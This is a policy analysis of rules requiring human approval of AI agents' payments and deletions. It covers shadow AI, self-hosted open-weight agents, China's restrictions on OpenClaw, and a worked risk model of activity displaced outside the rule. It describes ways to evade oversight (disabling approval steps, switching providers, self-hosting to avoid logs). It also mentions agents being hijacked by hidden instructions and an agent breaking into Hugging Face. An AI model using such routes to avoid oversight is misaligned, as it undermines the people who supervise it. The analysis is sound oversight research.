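Employees can keep using AI after their employer prohibits it. The research firm Gartner surveyed 302 cybersecurity leaders between March and May 2025. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) reports that 69% of their organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public generative AI tools.

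That figure is a share of organisations, so it shows little about how much prohibited use there was. In a group of 100 companies with 1,000 employees each, the result would be 69% whether three people or half the staff in each of 69 companies used a banned tool, provided that the security leaders noticed. Those users would make up 0.2% of all employees in the first case and 34.5% in the second. The figure also counts organisations that only suspected prohibited use together with those that had evidence of it, and it covers public generative AI tools, which include ordinary chatbots that take no action by themselves.

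Gomes uses the survey to argue more broadly that restrictions push people without a supervised alternative towards "shadow AI", meaning tools the organisation has not approved and cannot monitor. That is plausible, but the survey does not test it. A test would have to show what employees did before the ban and whether those with an approved alternative broke it less often.

A company could measure the displacement by combining network records of banned services used on office computers with an anonymous survey of employees about use on their own phones and laptops. If recorded use falls from 500 tasks a day to 50 after a ban, while reported use on personal devices rises from 30 to 150, the leakage rate is 120/450, or about 27%. If the company introduced the ban in one department first, it could use another as a comparison group to account for growth in personal-device use that would have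 happened anyway.

### Why a company ban and a law work differently

A company's ban applies to its employees but not to the vendor, so the banned product may still be available on an employee's phone. The employee gets most of the benefit of ignoring the ban, such as finishing work early, while the company bears much of the risk. A law that requires vendors to build in an approval step can prevent this, because the product on the phone would include that step too. But such a law gives the company itself a reason to look for ways around it, and the company has lawyers and a budget that a single employee does not have.

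Employees are likely to evade bans on AI more often for writing, research and coding than for payments, because payments are harder to hide. A clerk can easily paste an email into a banned chatbot. But to have a banned agent pay invoices, the clerk would have to give it the company's bank login, and the payments would appear in the bank's records.

A company might respond to an oversight law by banning agents altogether, because a ban is cheaper than organising supervision. An estimate based on company policies would then count the banned activity as stopped, even if employees secretly continued some of it. Suppose that 60 of 100 units of activity continue under supervision and companies ban the other 40, but employees secretly continue 10 of those. If the risk per unit is 10 before the law, 4 under supervision and 16 in secret use, average risk across the original 100 units falls from 10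 to 0.6 × 4 + 0.1 × 16 = 4.0. An estimate based only on company policies would be 2.4.

Those 10 units count towards the displaced share only if the law does not cover them. The AI Act defines a deployer as someone who uses a system "under its authority". If a recruiter secretly ranked applicants with a banned tool, the hotel chain could argue that the tool was never under its authority. If a court disagreed, the secret use would be a breach and not displacement. Either way, the company would have no log of what the tool did and no way to stop it.

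Employers can reduce secret use of agents more directly than legislators can, by offering staff an approved agent that does the same work and keeps a record. This is less likely to satisfy employees who object to the approval step itself, some of whom can run an agent on their own machines.

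## Self-hosted agents and open-weight models

An employee who runs an agent at home usually hosts only part of it. The software that controls the agent may run on the employee's laptop while the model that chooses each step runs on a provider's servers. Other companies run the email and bank accounts that the agent uses. A rule's reach depends on who runs each part.

### Who could enforce a rule

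*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) studied how outsiders might detect AI systems operating beyond human control, and divided an agent into layers. Four parts matter for an oversight rule. The model decides what to do next. The control software, or harness, gives the model its instructions, carries out its decisions and keeps a memory of earlier steps. Both need hardware. The agent also needs accounts with banks, email services and websites to affect anything beyond that hardware.

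An approval step is normally part of the control software. When the model outputs an instruction to pay an invoice, the software either sends the payment or waits for a person to confirm it.

| Part | If another company runs it | If the user runs it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The provider can log requests, refuse them or close the account | Nobody else can log its use or withdraw it |
| Control software | The vendor can build in an approval step | The user can switch the step off or rewrite the code |
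| Hardware | The cloud company can identify the customer and shut down the machine | Only someone with access to the machine can inspect it, such as an employer on an office computer |
| Outside accounts | The bank, email service or website can ask for confirmation or block the account | A user can run an email server, but not a bank |

A provider that hosts the model has limited control over approvals. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) points out that the provider sees the model's inputs and outputs but not the agent's tools or actions. If the wholesaler runs its own control software, the provider may see the model propose a €3,000 payment, but it can't see whether a person approved it. A law could require providers to close the accounts of customers who skip approvals, but someone else would have to identify those customers.

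Providers can also discourage the use of particular control software. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's platform economy is an AI deployment engine* reports that when a free program called OpenClaw became popular in 2026, Anthropic announced that subscribers to its Claude Code service would pay extra to use the two together. The company cited engineering constraints. Anyone who objected could connect OpenClaw to another company's model.

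A provider's logs are more useful after something has gone wrong. The victim of a harmful agent can't see whose account it used, and the provider, which has that record, doesn't see the harm. When an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face in 2026, Hugging Face reconstructed the attack while OpenAI separately looked into odd activity in one of its own tests, and they identified the source only when the two investigations connected.

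Chocron and colleagues propose a way to connect them sooner. An authority puts a distinctive code where the agent will read it, such as a reference number in a support message, and asks providers to search for the code in their logs from that short period. The method also works for open-weight models that a company hosts, but not for models on the user's own hardware. It needs logs, and Bollinger and colleagues report that some providers let business customers switch logging off.

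An agent that runs entirely on the user's hardware, including its model, leaves no account or log with a model provider. One engineer told Bollinger and colleagues that such an agent's traces look the same as those of a person using the same computer, browser and internet connection. But the agent still has to send emails and payments through other companies' services. A rule requiring banks to demand confirmation would therefore apply to local agents as well as hosted ones, if the bank could tell that an agent was paying.

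The developer of an open-weight model can't intervene after release either. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) gives the example of a faulty GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. OpenAI could not do the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which users were downloading more than three million times a month. Users can also remove the safeguards that developers build into open-weight models.

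Licence conditions offer little protection. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its open-weight models, but *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that people used them for Chinese military purposes. Large companies with legal departments would probably comply with a licence that required human approval, but few others would.

Most people who use an open-weight model don't need to host it. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *オープンウェイトモデルの比較*, a comparison of open-weight models, listed 29 providers for GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. If one provider began to demand proof of approval, a customer could rent the same model from another. Switching might take some work, since *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that providers of the same model list similar prices but differ in speed, in the length of text they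 accept and in compatibility. But it would be far easier than buying hardware, so a law that bound only domestic providers might push a lot of activity to foreign ones, even if nobody hosted their own model.

### OpenClaw in China

In early 2026 Chinese authorities restricted OpenClaw, a self-hosted agent, just as people were rushing to install it. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger had released it in November 2025 under the name Clawd. Gordon (2026) explains in *‘Raise a lobster’* that OpenClaw is control software without a model. Users install it on their own machines, choose a company's model to do the reasoning, and connect OpenClaw to their email, calendars and messaging apps. It can then answer messages or make reservations by itself.

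Chinese users called this "raising a lobster", after the program's logo. In March nearly 1,000 people queued outside Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen to have engineers install it. One programmer in Beijing started an installation business that grew to more than 100 employees and 7,000 orders within weeks, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Caixin Global (2026) reported on 9 March that Tencent and ByteDance were offering free installation to attract customers for their cloud services.

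China's National Vulnerability Database had already warned in early February that badly configured OpenClaw installations could expose computers to attack, according to The Online Citizen's *China restricts OpenClaw AI on government devices amid security concerns*.

On 11 March, Bloomberg reported that Chinese state-owned enterprises and government agencies, including the largest banks, had received notices in recent days warning them against installing OpenClaw on office devices (*China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies*, The Star, 2026). Some notices banned employees from installing it on office computers and on personal phones that used the company's network. One source said the ban extended to the families of military personnel. Other notices required only prior approval, and several organisations had to report existing installations for security checks and possible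 removal. Bloomberg relied on anonymous sources, and the two government bodies it asked for comment did not immediately reply.

Even the milder of these notices required permission to use the program at all, not approval of each action, so the notices were not oversight rules in the usual sense. Guidance that the vulnerability database published at about the same time came closer to oversight rules. It told users to give agents as few permissions as possible and not to disable audit logs, according to Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines*, but it was advice to users in general.

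Local governments, meanwhile, were paying people to use the software. Shenzhen's Longgang district offered grants of up to 10 million yuan ($1.4 million) to companies run by one person, and a district in Wuxi proposed support of up to 5 million yuan in a draft plan published on 9 March. A state-backed computing platform gave each OpenClaw user 10 million free tokens (the units of text that models process), according to *China's OpenClaw boom*.

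Another Shenzhen district, Futian, began using its own version the weekend before Bloomberg's report. China Daily's *AI assists smart governance in Futian* (2026) describes how this version checks documents for health permits and sorts complaints from the public. For permits, at least, it gives officials an opinion to consider, so a person still seems to make the decision.

Competition for customers explains the launches of domestic versions of OpenClaw better than the restrictions do. The AI company SenseTime announced on 12 March, a day after Bloomberg's report, that it had connected its office assistant to OpenClaw, but it can hardly have built the connection in a day, and most of its rivals were earlier. MiniMax launched MaxClaw in late February. According to Liu and Osawa's *Tencent Bets on OpenClaw to Make Up for Lost Ground*, a product manager at Tencent thought of its version, QClaw,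 soon after OpenClaw became popular in January. By 9 March, five large cloud companies already offered one-click installation, according to China Innovation Watch's *OpenClaw’s China frenzy* (2026).

### Looking for displacement in the Chinese figures

The notices left plenty of room for agent use to move elsewhere. A bank employee could still run OpenClaw on a laptop at home, and a nearby private company could apply for a subsidy to use what the bank had forbidden. Free or cheap substitutes were already available when the notices arrived.

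Some of those substitutes, however, were easier to supervise than the original. Chinese cloud companies often run OpenClaw in isolation on their own servers instead of on the customer's device, according to Caixin Global (2026). If an employee switched from OpenClaw on an office computer to one of these services, the provider could keep logs and close the account, but the bank's data would be on another company's servers. It is unclear whether the notices allowed such a switch.

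Finding out what happened would require data on how much people used agents, but the published figures mostly count installations that anyone can detect from the internet:

- SecurityScorecard, an American security company, counted 85,000 active installations in China and 48,900 in the United States in mid-March, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. An earlier count by the same company found just over 40,000 worldwide, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*.
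- Two undated versions of Bitsight's *Openclaw Products Global Footprint* put the number in China at 21,241 and 36,350.
- *ASTELD* (2026) cites reports of more than 500,000 worldwide in late March.

Growth and differences in method could both explain why the counts vary, but no such count would measure displacement. An installation might handle a thousand tasks a day or none. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* adds that many operators reportedly connect through services that hide their installations from scans. An agent behind a bank's firewall might not appear in scans either. The figures also don't separate state banks from other users.

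National totals are too broad to show whether particular institutions have given up agents. China's daily use of AI rose from 100 trillion tokens at the end of 2025 to 140 trillion by March 2026, according to China Briefing's *China's Agentic AI Boom*, but it might have risen even if every state bank had stopped using agents.

A fall in use at the banks would also have to be interpreted with care, because enthusiasm was fading generally. Many people gave up within a month because a local agent took too much time, skill and money, according to Global Voices' *China catches ‘lobster fever’ as cloud companies embrace OpenClaw* (2026). Sellers on a Chinese resale site were soon charging about 299 yuan ($44) to remove the program.

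Researchers could allow for this by comparing state banks with similar private firms that received no notice. Suppose agent tasks on office computers fell from 1,000 a day to 200 at the banks and from 1,000 to 600 at the private firms. The notices would then account for 400 of the 800 tasks lost at the banks. If tasks on employees' own devices rose by 100 more at the banks than at the private firms, the leakage rate would be 100/400, or 25%. Dividing by all 800 lost tasks would understate the rate as 12.5%.

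### How far open models trail closed ones

Self-hosting is less attractive if the models people can download are much worse than those they can only rent. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The difference was 8 points on its index of general capability, about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

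The lag is longer for some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at about seven months for a test of visual reasoning in September 2026 and six to seven months for cybersecurity in October. Government testers found similar lags for GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June. The American testing centre CAISI judged it similar overall to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that it performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, on one set of cybersecurity tasks. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) reports that AISI put the overall lag in cybersecurity at four to seven months, down from six to ten months in 2025.

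These figures describe the best open models, which are too large for an ordinary computer. A model's parameters alone take up

memory = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

Users often compress a model to about half a byte per parameter, which somewhat reduces its quality. The table assumes this compression for three models from Artificial Analysis' November comparison. The last column gives the smallest number of 48-gigabyte graphics cards that could hold the parameters. In practice, a model also needs memory for the text it is working on.

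| Model | Parameters | Intelligence score | Memory for parameters | 48 GB cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 46 | 1,400 GB | 30 |
| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | 32 | 377 GB | 8 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 27 billion | 20 | 13.5 GB | 1 |

A user with one card therefore gets a model that scores less than half as much as the best open model, so the four-month lag understates what that user gives up.

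Sources disagree about how much this matters. A software engineer told Bollinger and colleagues that models running on consumer hardware costing under $5,000 are "really not that smart". But Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less before. In Epoch AI's later scores, a 35-billion-parameter model that Alibaba released in February 2026 matches Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic's largest model of August 2025.

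Both views could be right. An index of general capability measures how well a model answers many separate questions, while an agent has to complete a long series of steps without a serious mistake. Whether a small model can pay invoices reliably matters more to the wholesaler than how far it trails the best model. Once it can, further progress by closed models gives the wholesaler little reason to keep paying for one.

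### What the exit would cost

The cheapest form of self-hosting needs no special hardware. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) tested seven control programs, including OpenClaw, on one computer with 16 processor cores. The computer needed no graphics card because providers hosted the models. If the payments law bound only companies that sell complete agents, the wholesaler could install OpenClaw on a similar computer and rent a model.

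The wholesaler would need to host the model as well only if the law also bound model providers and no foreign provider would serve it. *ClawArena* (2026) ran two open-weight models on four 48-gigabyte cards, a reasonable guide to a modest installation. If each card costs €7,000 and lasts three years, and electricity and a technician's time come to €15,000 a year, the total is about €24,300 a year. Approving 400 invoices a day costs €40,000 a year, so the wholesaler would save about €15,700 a year.

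That leaves out mistakes. Let A be the yearly cost of approvals, H the yearly cost of hardware, M the cost of running it, n the number of invoices, e the extra errors per invoice when a weaker model works unchecked, and l the average loss from an error. Hosting the model pays if

A > H + M + n·e·l

With 100,000 invoices a year and an average loss of €200 per error, the saving disappears once the local agent makes about 0.8 extra errors per 1,000 invoices. A firm with 20 invoices a day would spend only €2,000 a year on approvals, so it could not recover even the cost of the cards. The fully local exit is therefore most attractive to firms with many simple, low-value transactions and to hobbyists who already own a powerful computer.

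These prices may also rise. An engineer told Bollinger and colleagues that the price of computer memory tripled between 2024 and early 2026, which pushes people toward cloud providers.

Low prices are another reason to rent. In July 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) measured the average cost of a task in its tests at $1.80 with Claude Opus 4.8, $0.32 with GLM-5.2 and $0.04 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The last two have open weights, but users can get these prices without owning hardware.

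Chocron and colleagues call hosted models the default for capable agents. Several of the experts Bollinger and colleagues interviewed agree, and expect local machines to carry out the work while a hosted model does the reasoning. Neither study reports what percentage of agents use hosted models. Fully local agents are the ones that matter for avoiding oversight through self-hosting, but they are also the hardest to count, and a survey based on providers' records would miss them.

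Some attackers use hosted models even though they have strong reasons to avoid a provider's logs. Chocron and colleagues cite a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude Code to spy on about thirty targets, and a lone attacker who used Claude Code and GPT-4.1 to break into several Mexican government bodies. But providers' logs help investigators find such cases, so attackers who run local models may be underrepresented among known cases.

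A company can lawfully avoid a rule by self-hosting only if the rule binds vendors or providers. The Spanish hotel chain would still have its duties under the AI Act if it hosted its hiring agent itself, but regulators would have more trouble discovering a breach without a vendor to ask.

### Why American firms use Chinese models

American firms are moving some of their work to Chinese models, apparently more to save money than to avoid American rules. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites evidence that saving money is the motive, and quotes a developer who estimated that an hour of AI-assisted coding cost about $10 with a leading American model and under 50 cents with DeepSeek. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, estimates that Chinese models cost between a twentieth and a fifth as much as American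 ones.

Quality is also a reason to choose an open-weight model. Gordon reports that Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, called Alibaba's open-weight Qwen model very good, fast and cheap. Airbnb used it for its customer service agent. Gordon adds that open models keep a company from depending on one provider, which may help start-ups cope with changing regulations and export controls. But Gordon names no firm that chose an open model to avoid a rule.

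A firm that switches models to save money would have switched without an oversight rule, so the switch is not displacement. Counting it would inflate the displaced share (d), much as counting all shadow bank lending exaggerates the effect of bank regulation. A model's country of origin is also a poor guide to who can supervise it. American companies such as Databricks and Together AI host Chinese models, and an American law can bind these companies even if it can't bind the developer.

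Still, these firms may react faster to a later rule. They have already adapted their systems to a model they can run anywhere, so moving from an American host to a foreign one, or to their own servers, would take less work than it would for a firm built around a closed model. Rules could also begin to affect which models companies choose if they treat open and closed models differently. A voluntary White House framework provides for cyber-risk reviews of some closed models but not open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A voluntary review is a small burden, but if it became compulsory and still excluded open models, companies would have a reason to prefer them.

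### The open-weight paradox

In "The Open-Weight Paradox", Gomes applies the argument about shadow AI to restrictions on open-weight models. People who lose access to these models may turn to unapproved tools, foreign providers and illegal supply chains, so authorities would see less of what they do. Gomes expects more of them to stay where auditors can check their work if they have a supervised alternative, such as a subsidised, monitored cloud service.

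The evidence for this is indirect. Gomes points to US export controls on AI chips. The Justice Department broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. This proves that some buyers evaded the controls, but it doesn't establish how many. The network would have replaced 10% of lost legal sales if the controls had cut those sales by $1.6 billion, but 1% if they had cut them by $16 billion. Other smugglers presumably escaped detection, so the total share replaced by smuggling would be higher. Smuggling is also a crime, and a buyer who needs thousands of chips has little in common with a firm that wants to skip an approval step.

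Gomes also cites the growth of open-weight models. Hugging Face hosted more than two million of them by 2025. But people had good reasons to download these models even where there were no restrictions, as the American firms show. The total also includes many modified copies of the same models, and a copy on a server may never be used to run an agent. Gartner's survey of banned tools does not test the argument either.

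*Who Does Withholding Delay?* suggests that anyone who claims a restriction gains time, or that a release spreads a capability, should name the people affected and list what each group could use instead. The paper also distinguishes the lag between open and closed models from the time people need to switch to an open one. An open model might match a closed one after six months, but a bank could take two years to adopt it, while a hobbyist might need an afternoon.

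Applied to the payments law, this gives different answers for different users. A hobbyist with a powerful computer could run everything locally at almost no extra cost, as Gomes would predict. The wholesaler would more likely rent a model from a foreign provider. That provider would keep an account record and perhaps a log, but the wholesaler's own regulator might not be able to obtain either. A Chinese bank employee might move to a domestic cloud service and become easier to supervise. Because Gomes's prediction fits some users better than others, an estimate of risk outside the rule (r2) should treat them separately.

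Gomes proposes building checks into AI chips. The initial rules would require chips to keep a signed record of large training runs, tie copies of the most capable models to approved machines, and report to an authority at regular intervals. These checks could show where powerful models are running, but not whether a person approved a payment. Gomes acknowledges that older chips with few or no checks would stay in use for years. A wholesaler that bought four graphics cards in 2026 could therefore keep running its agent on them after the rules took effect.

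## A worked estimate for a human-approval rule

Suppose a market the size of the European Union requires a person's approval before an AI agent makes an irreversible payment, deletes records or signs a contract. The law applies to companies, including foreign ones, that sell agents to customers in that market or run agents for them. It exempts companies with fewer than 50 employees and does not cover agents that a firm builds or installs for itself. A multinational can also have a foreign subsidiary buy an agent abroad and use it to pay the whole group's bills, so each of the four ways to avoid the rule is available to some companies.

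### The starting assumptions

The estimate starts from 100 units of unsupervised activity, which represent all the payments, deletions and signatures that agents would make without a person's approval if there were no law.

Those 100 units exclude most of what agents do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers almost a million actions by its customers' agents, such as running a command or sending an email. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, and 73% of all actions appeared to have a person involved in some way. If the 73% also held for irreversible actions, about 2,200 of every million actions would be irreversible with no person involved. This estimate is rough because the data come from one provider, nearly half the actions were software work, and an AI model classified them.

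Every number in the next table is an assumption.

| Input | Base case | High case | Evidence that bounds it | How loosely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units that comply (c) | 70 | 70 | None for an approval rule | Hardly at all |
| Units that stop (s) | 20 | 10 | None directly; it is what remains after c and d | Hardly at all |
| Units displaced (d) | 10 | 20 | Leakage of 33% and 43% from British bank rules | Loosely, since loans are not agents |
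| Risk before the rule (r0) | 1 | 1 | None needed; it sets the scale | Exact |
| Risk under approval (r1) | 0.4 | 0.4 | Trials in which reviewers caught 14% to 54% of errors | Fairly loosely, and 0.4 looks optimistic |
| Risk outside the rule (r2) | 1.5 | 1.5 | Figures on card fraud and on hijacked agents | Very loosely |

In the base case, 30 units are no longer carried out under the rule. Ten of them move outside its reach and the rest stop, which matches the British leakage rate of about one third. The high case doubles the rate to two thirds, because agents have closer substitutes than bank loans do and an approval rule is a heavier burden.

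The weakest number in the estimate is the 70 units that comply. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 62% of users of its coding agent had at some point bypassed permission prompts or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands. They were free to do so, and fewer would if the law required approval, but many people evidently dislike approving each step.

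Total risk does not depend much on this number. If only 50 units complied and leakage stayed at one third, about 33 would stop and 17 would move. Total risk would be 0.45 of its old level instead of 0.43, because activity that stops carries no risk. The main loss would be the useful work agents stopped doing.

### Where the displaced units go

| Exit | Units in the base case | Risk per unit |
|---|---|---|
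| Internal use | 4 | 1.0 |
| Exempt small firm | 3 | 1.5 |
| Self-hosting | 2 | 2.5 |
| Another jurisdiction | 1 | 1.5 |

The average risk is (4 × 1.0 + 3 × 1.5 + 2 × 2.5 + 1 × 1.5)/10 = 1.5. The high case doubles the units at each exit, so the average stays the same.

Internal use gets the most units because building an agent pays best for firms with many transactions, and those firms account for much of the activity. Its risk stays at 1.0, assuming these firms keep the controls they had before. That figure would be too low for an AI developer whose agents can escape a test environment.

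Small bookkeeping firms could take over payments for many larger clients, but each client would have to trust the bookkeeper with its bank account. The firms get three units, and their risk is somewhat higher because they have fewer people to notice an error.

Self-hosting gets two units. *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI*, from the analyst firm Constellation Research, predicts that businesses will adopt open-weight models faster than they will start running models themselves. If so, most of these two units would come from firms that install free control software and rent a model. To avoid double counting, a firm that writes its own agent counts under internal use, whatever hardware it uses.

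Another jurisdiction gets only one unit because this law, like the GDPR, applies based on where the customer is, and few domestic firms seem to have moved data abroad to escape the GDPR. If the law applied only to domestic vendors, one unit would be far too low.

### The result

Total risk after the rule, as a share of its old level, is:

- **Base case:** 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.43
- **High case:** 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.58

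In the base case, the rule removes 0.57 of the old risk. Supervision removes 0.42 and stopped activity removes 0.20, but the extra risk of the displaced units adds back 0.05.

The rule fails if total risk returns to 1. Solving for the risk outside the rule gives

r2 = (1 − c·r1)/d

which is 0.72/0.1 = 7.2 in the base case and 0.72/0.2 = 3.6 in the high case. Displaced activity would have to become about seven times as risky as it was before, or nearly four times, for the law to do more harm than good.

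Two published multiples are higher than that, though neither measures r2. The first is from the European Banking Authority and European Central Bank. Their *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* found that card fraud rates were about 17 times higher when the other party was outside the European Economic Area than for domestic payments. Outside the area, the law may not require strong customer authentication, in which payers must prove their identity in a second way, such as with a code on their phone. If r2 were 17, the rule would nearly double total risk in the base case, to 1.98.

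But domestic and distant card payments differ in more than authentication. Thieves with stolen card numbers can seek out foreign shops with weak checks, and fraud rates outside the area were high even for authenticated payments. The wholesaler would not attract those thieves by routing its usual invoices through a subsidiary. A closer comparison is between card payments with and without authentication in the same region. Fraud rates by value were twice as high without authentication inside the area and three times as high without it outside. The starting assumptions make activity outside the rule 3.75 times as risky as approved activity (1.5/0.4), slightly above that range.

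The second multiple concerns hijacking, in which someone hides instructions in an email or document to make an agent work for them. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, found that agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents using leading American models. If hijacking made up a tenth of the old risk and nothing else changed, a twelvefold rise would bring r2 to 0.9 + 1.2 = 2.1.

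Newer open models do better. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), none of the publicly known hijacking attacks succeeded against that model, although tailored attacks succeeded against it sooner than against closed American models. A risk of 2.5 for self-hosted agents therefore seems cautious for ordinary errors and fraud.

### Approvals without real review

If people approve almost everything without looking, r1 might be 0.9. Total risk then rises to 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.15 = 0.78 in the base case and 0.93 in the high case.

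Experiments suggest that r1 is closer to 0.9 than to 0.4 for routine approvals. If the errors people miss are on average as harmful as the ones they catch, r1 is 1 minus the share of errors they catch, so an r1 of 0.4 requires them to catch 60%.

The most favourable result comes from a small study, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), in which 12 employees of a technology company judged answers that an agent had found on the web. They judged about three quarters correctly, but half the answers were already right. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers, or 54%, with the standard display and the same number with an improved one. The improved display made them more confident about the wrong answers they failed to catch.

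In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people with some Python experience checked an agent's code. When the code contained an error that the automatic tests did not reveal, participants fixed it in 28 of 71 cases, or 39%. The rate ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks. Participants who missed an error were usually confident that the code was right.

Anthropic's test was much larger and more closely resembled routine approval. Its contractor had 1,053 paid testers work with a coding agent and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Testers rejected 13.6% of these commands overall, about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

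| Assumption about approvals | r1 | Total risk, base case | Total risk, high case | Break-even r2, base case | Break-even r2, high case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumption | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.58 | 7.2 | 3.6 |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' reviewers | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 6.8 | 3.4 |
| Dissanayake and colleagues' programmers | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 5.7 | 2.9 |
| Anthropic's testers | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
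| Almost no real review | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 3.7 | 1.9 |

In the last row, supervision removes only 0.07 of the old risk, while stopped activity still removes 0.20. The rule would then reduce risk mainly by making agents too inconvenient to use, and a ban would be a more honest way to stop people from using them.

Careful review is also expensive. Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study took nearly four minutes per answer. At that pace, reviewing the wholesaler's 400 daily invoices would take about 25 hours, so the firm would need more than three full-time reviewers. Legislators therefore can't choose r1 and c separately, because stricter review gives firms a stronger reason to stop using agents or to leave.

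Contracts may get more attention than invoices. Users of Anthropic's coding agent rejected 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans it presented for approval. They may have rejected many plans out of preference, so these rates don't measure how often users caught errors. Still, people seem to look harder at rarer and larger decisions.

The starting assumptions also treat an agent without human approval as having no check at all, which is becoming less true. In August 2026, Anthropic replaced human approval with an automated check as the default for many users of its coding agent. In the same test, the check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic was defending a change to its own product, and the commands involved code rather than payments. Still, the result shows that the benefit of human approval depends heavily on what checks an agent already has.

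The automated check missed 116 commands, and the testers caught six of those. A firm that kept the check and added a person would cut the remaining risk by about 5%, which makes r1 0.95 and total risk 0.82 in the base case. If a firm replaced the check with a person, it would miss 910 commands, nearly eight times as many as the check did. If all complying firms did this, total risk would rise to about 5.6 times its old level, and displacement would account for almost none of the increase.

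### A small chance of a very large harm

An average of 2.5 for self-hosted agents could hide a rare disaster. Let p be the extra chance per year, caused by the rule, that an agent at this exit does enormous damage, and let H be that damage as a multiple of all the harm in a normal year before the rule. Expected risk in the base case becomes

0.43 + p·H

The rule fails if p·H exceeds 0.57, where p is the extra chance of a disaster and H is the harm it would do, measured in years of ordinary harm. The disaster would therefore have to do more than 57 years' worth of ordinary harm if p is 1 in 100, or more than 570 years' worth if p is 1 in 1,000.

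A regulator could not learn p from experience in time. If p were 1 in 100 and the damage were 100 years' worth, expected risk would be 1.43, but in most years the regulator would measure 0.43 and conclude that the law was working.

Self-hosted models are becoming capable of serious damage. Government testers judged the open-weight model Kimi K3 able to attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once someone directed it and gave it network access, according to TechInformed. CAISI describes its results for the model as preliminary. But p includes only the extra chance of disaster that the rule creates. A criminal who wants to attack companies would use such a model whether or not a law required approval of payments. The rule adds to the danger when an ordinary firm moves its agent to a setting where its vendor can't monitor it, and a fault or a hijacker then causes the agent to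 do something much worse than produce a false invoice. The rule may also prevent disasters among the 70 units that comply, which would reduce p or make it negative.

For payments, p·H is probably well below 0.57, because a bank can cap what an account may send. No such cap applies to an agent that can delete a hospital's records, so the same law could pass this test for payments and fail it for deletions.

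### Cheaper self-hosting

Epoch AI found that the price per token for the same level of model performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. A person's time does not get cheaper in the same way, so the saving from avoiding an approval rule could grow each year.

Suppose self-hosted activity doubles every year and all the added units come from firms that used to comply. Each unit that moves raises risk by 2.5 − 0.4 = 2.1.

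| Year | Comply | Self-hosted | All displaced | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 2 | 10 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 68 | 4 | 12 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 64 | 8 | 16 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 56 | 16 | 24 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 40 | 32 | 40 | 1.06 |

The rule does more good than harm for four years but stops doing so in the fifth. The average r2 rises as the riskiest exit grows, so an analyst who kept using the earlier average of 1.5 would calculate 0.76 for the fifth year and miss the change.

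No data support the doubling, and several things could slow it. CAISI put the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the best models, twice the average lag that Epoch AI measured. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply, which could keep hardware expensive. Falling prices also make hosted agents cheaper, so not every price drop favours self-hosting.

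Better models might make self-hosting safer as well as more popular. If the risk of self-hosted activity fell from 2.5 to 1.5 by the fifth year, total risk would be 0.74 instead of 1.06.

### What the calculation leaves out

The largest omission is the benefit people lose, especially from the 20 units that stop. Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted its automated check completed about 25% more code changes than others. The adopters chose the check and may have been more productive anyway, so 25% is probably too high an estimate of the output lost to approvals.

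For work like the wholesaler's, approving an invoice in one minute costs about €0.40. Suppose that paying it by hand costs €1 more than using an agent. Averaged over all the payments the law covers, approvals and manual work then cost roughly 0.7 × €0.40 + 0.2 × €1 = €0.48 per payment. If such quick approvals give an r1 of 0.9, the rule removes 22% of the old harm, so it pays for itself only if that harm was above €2.18 per payment, or about 11 errors of €200 in every 1,000 payments.

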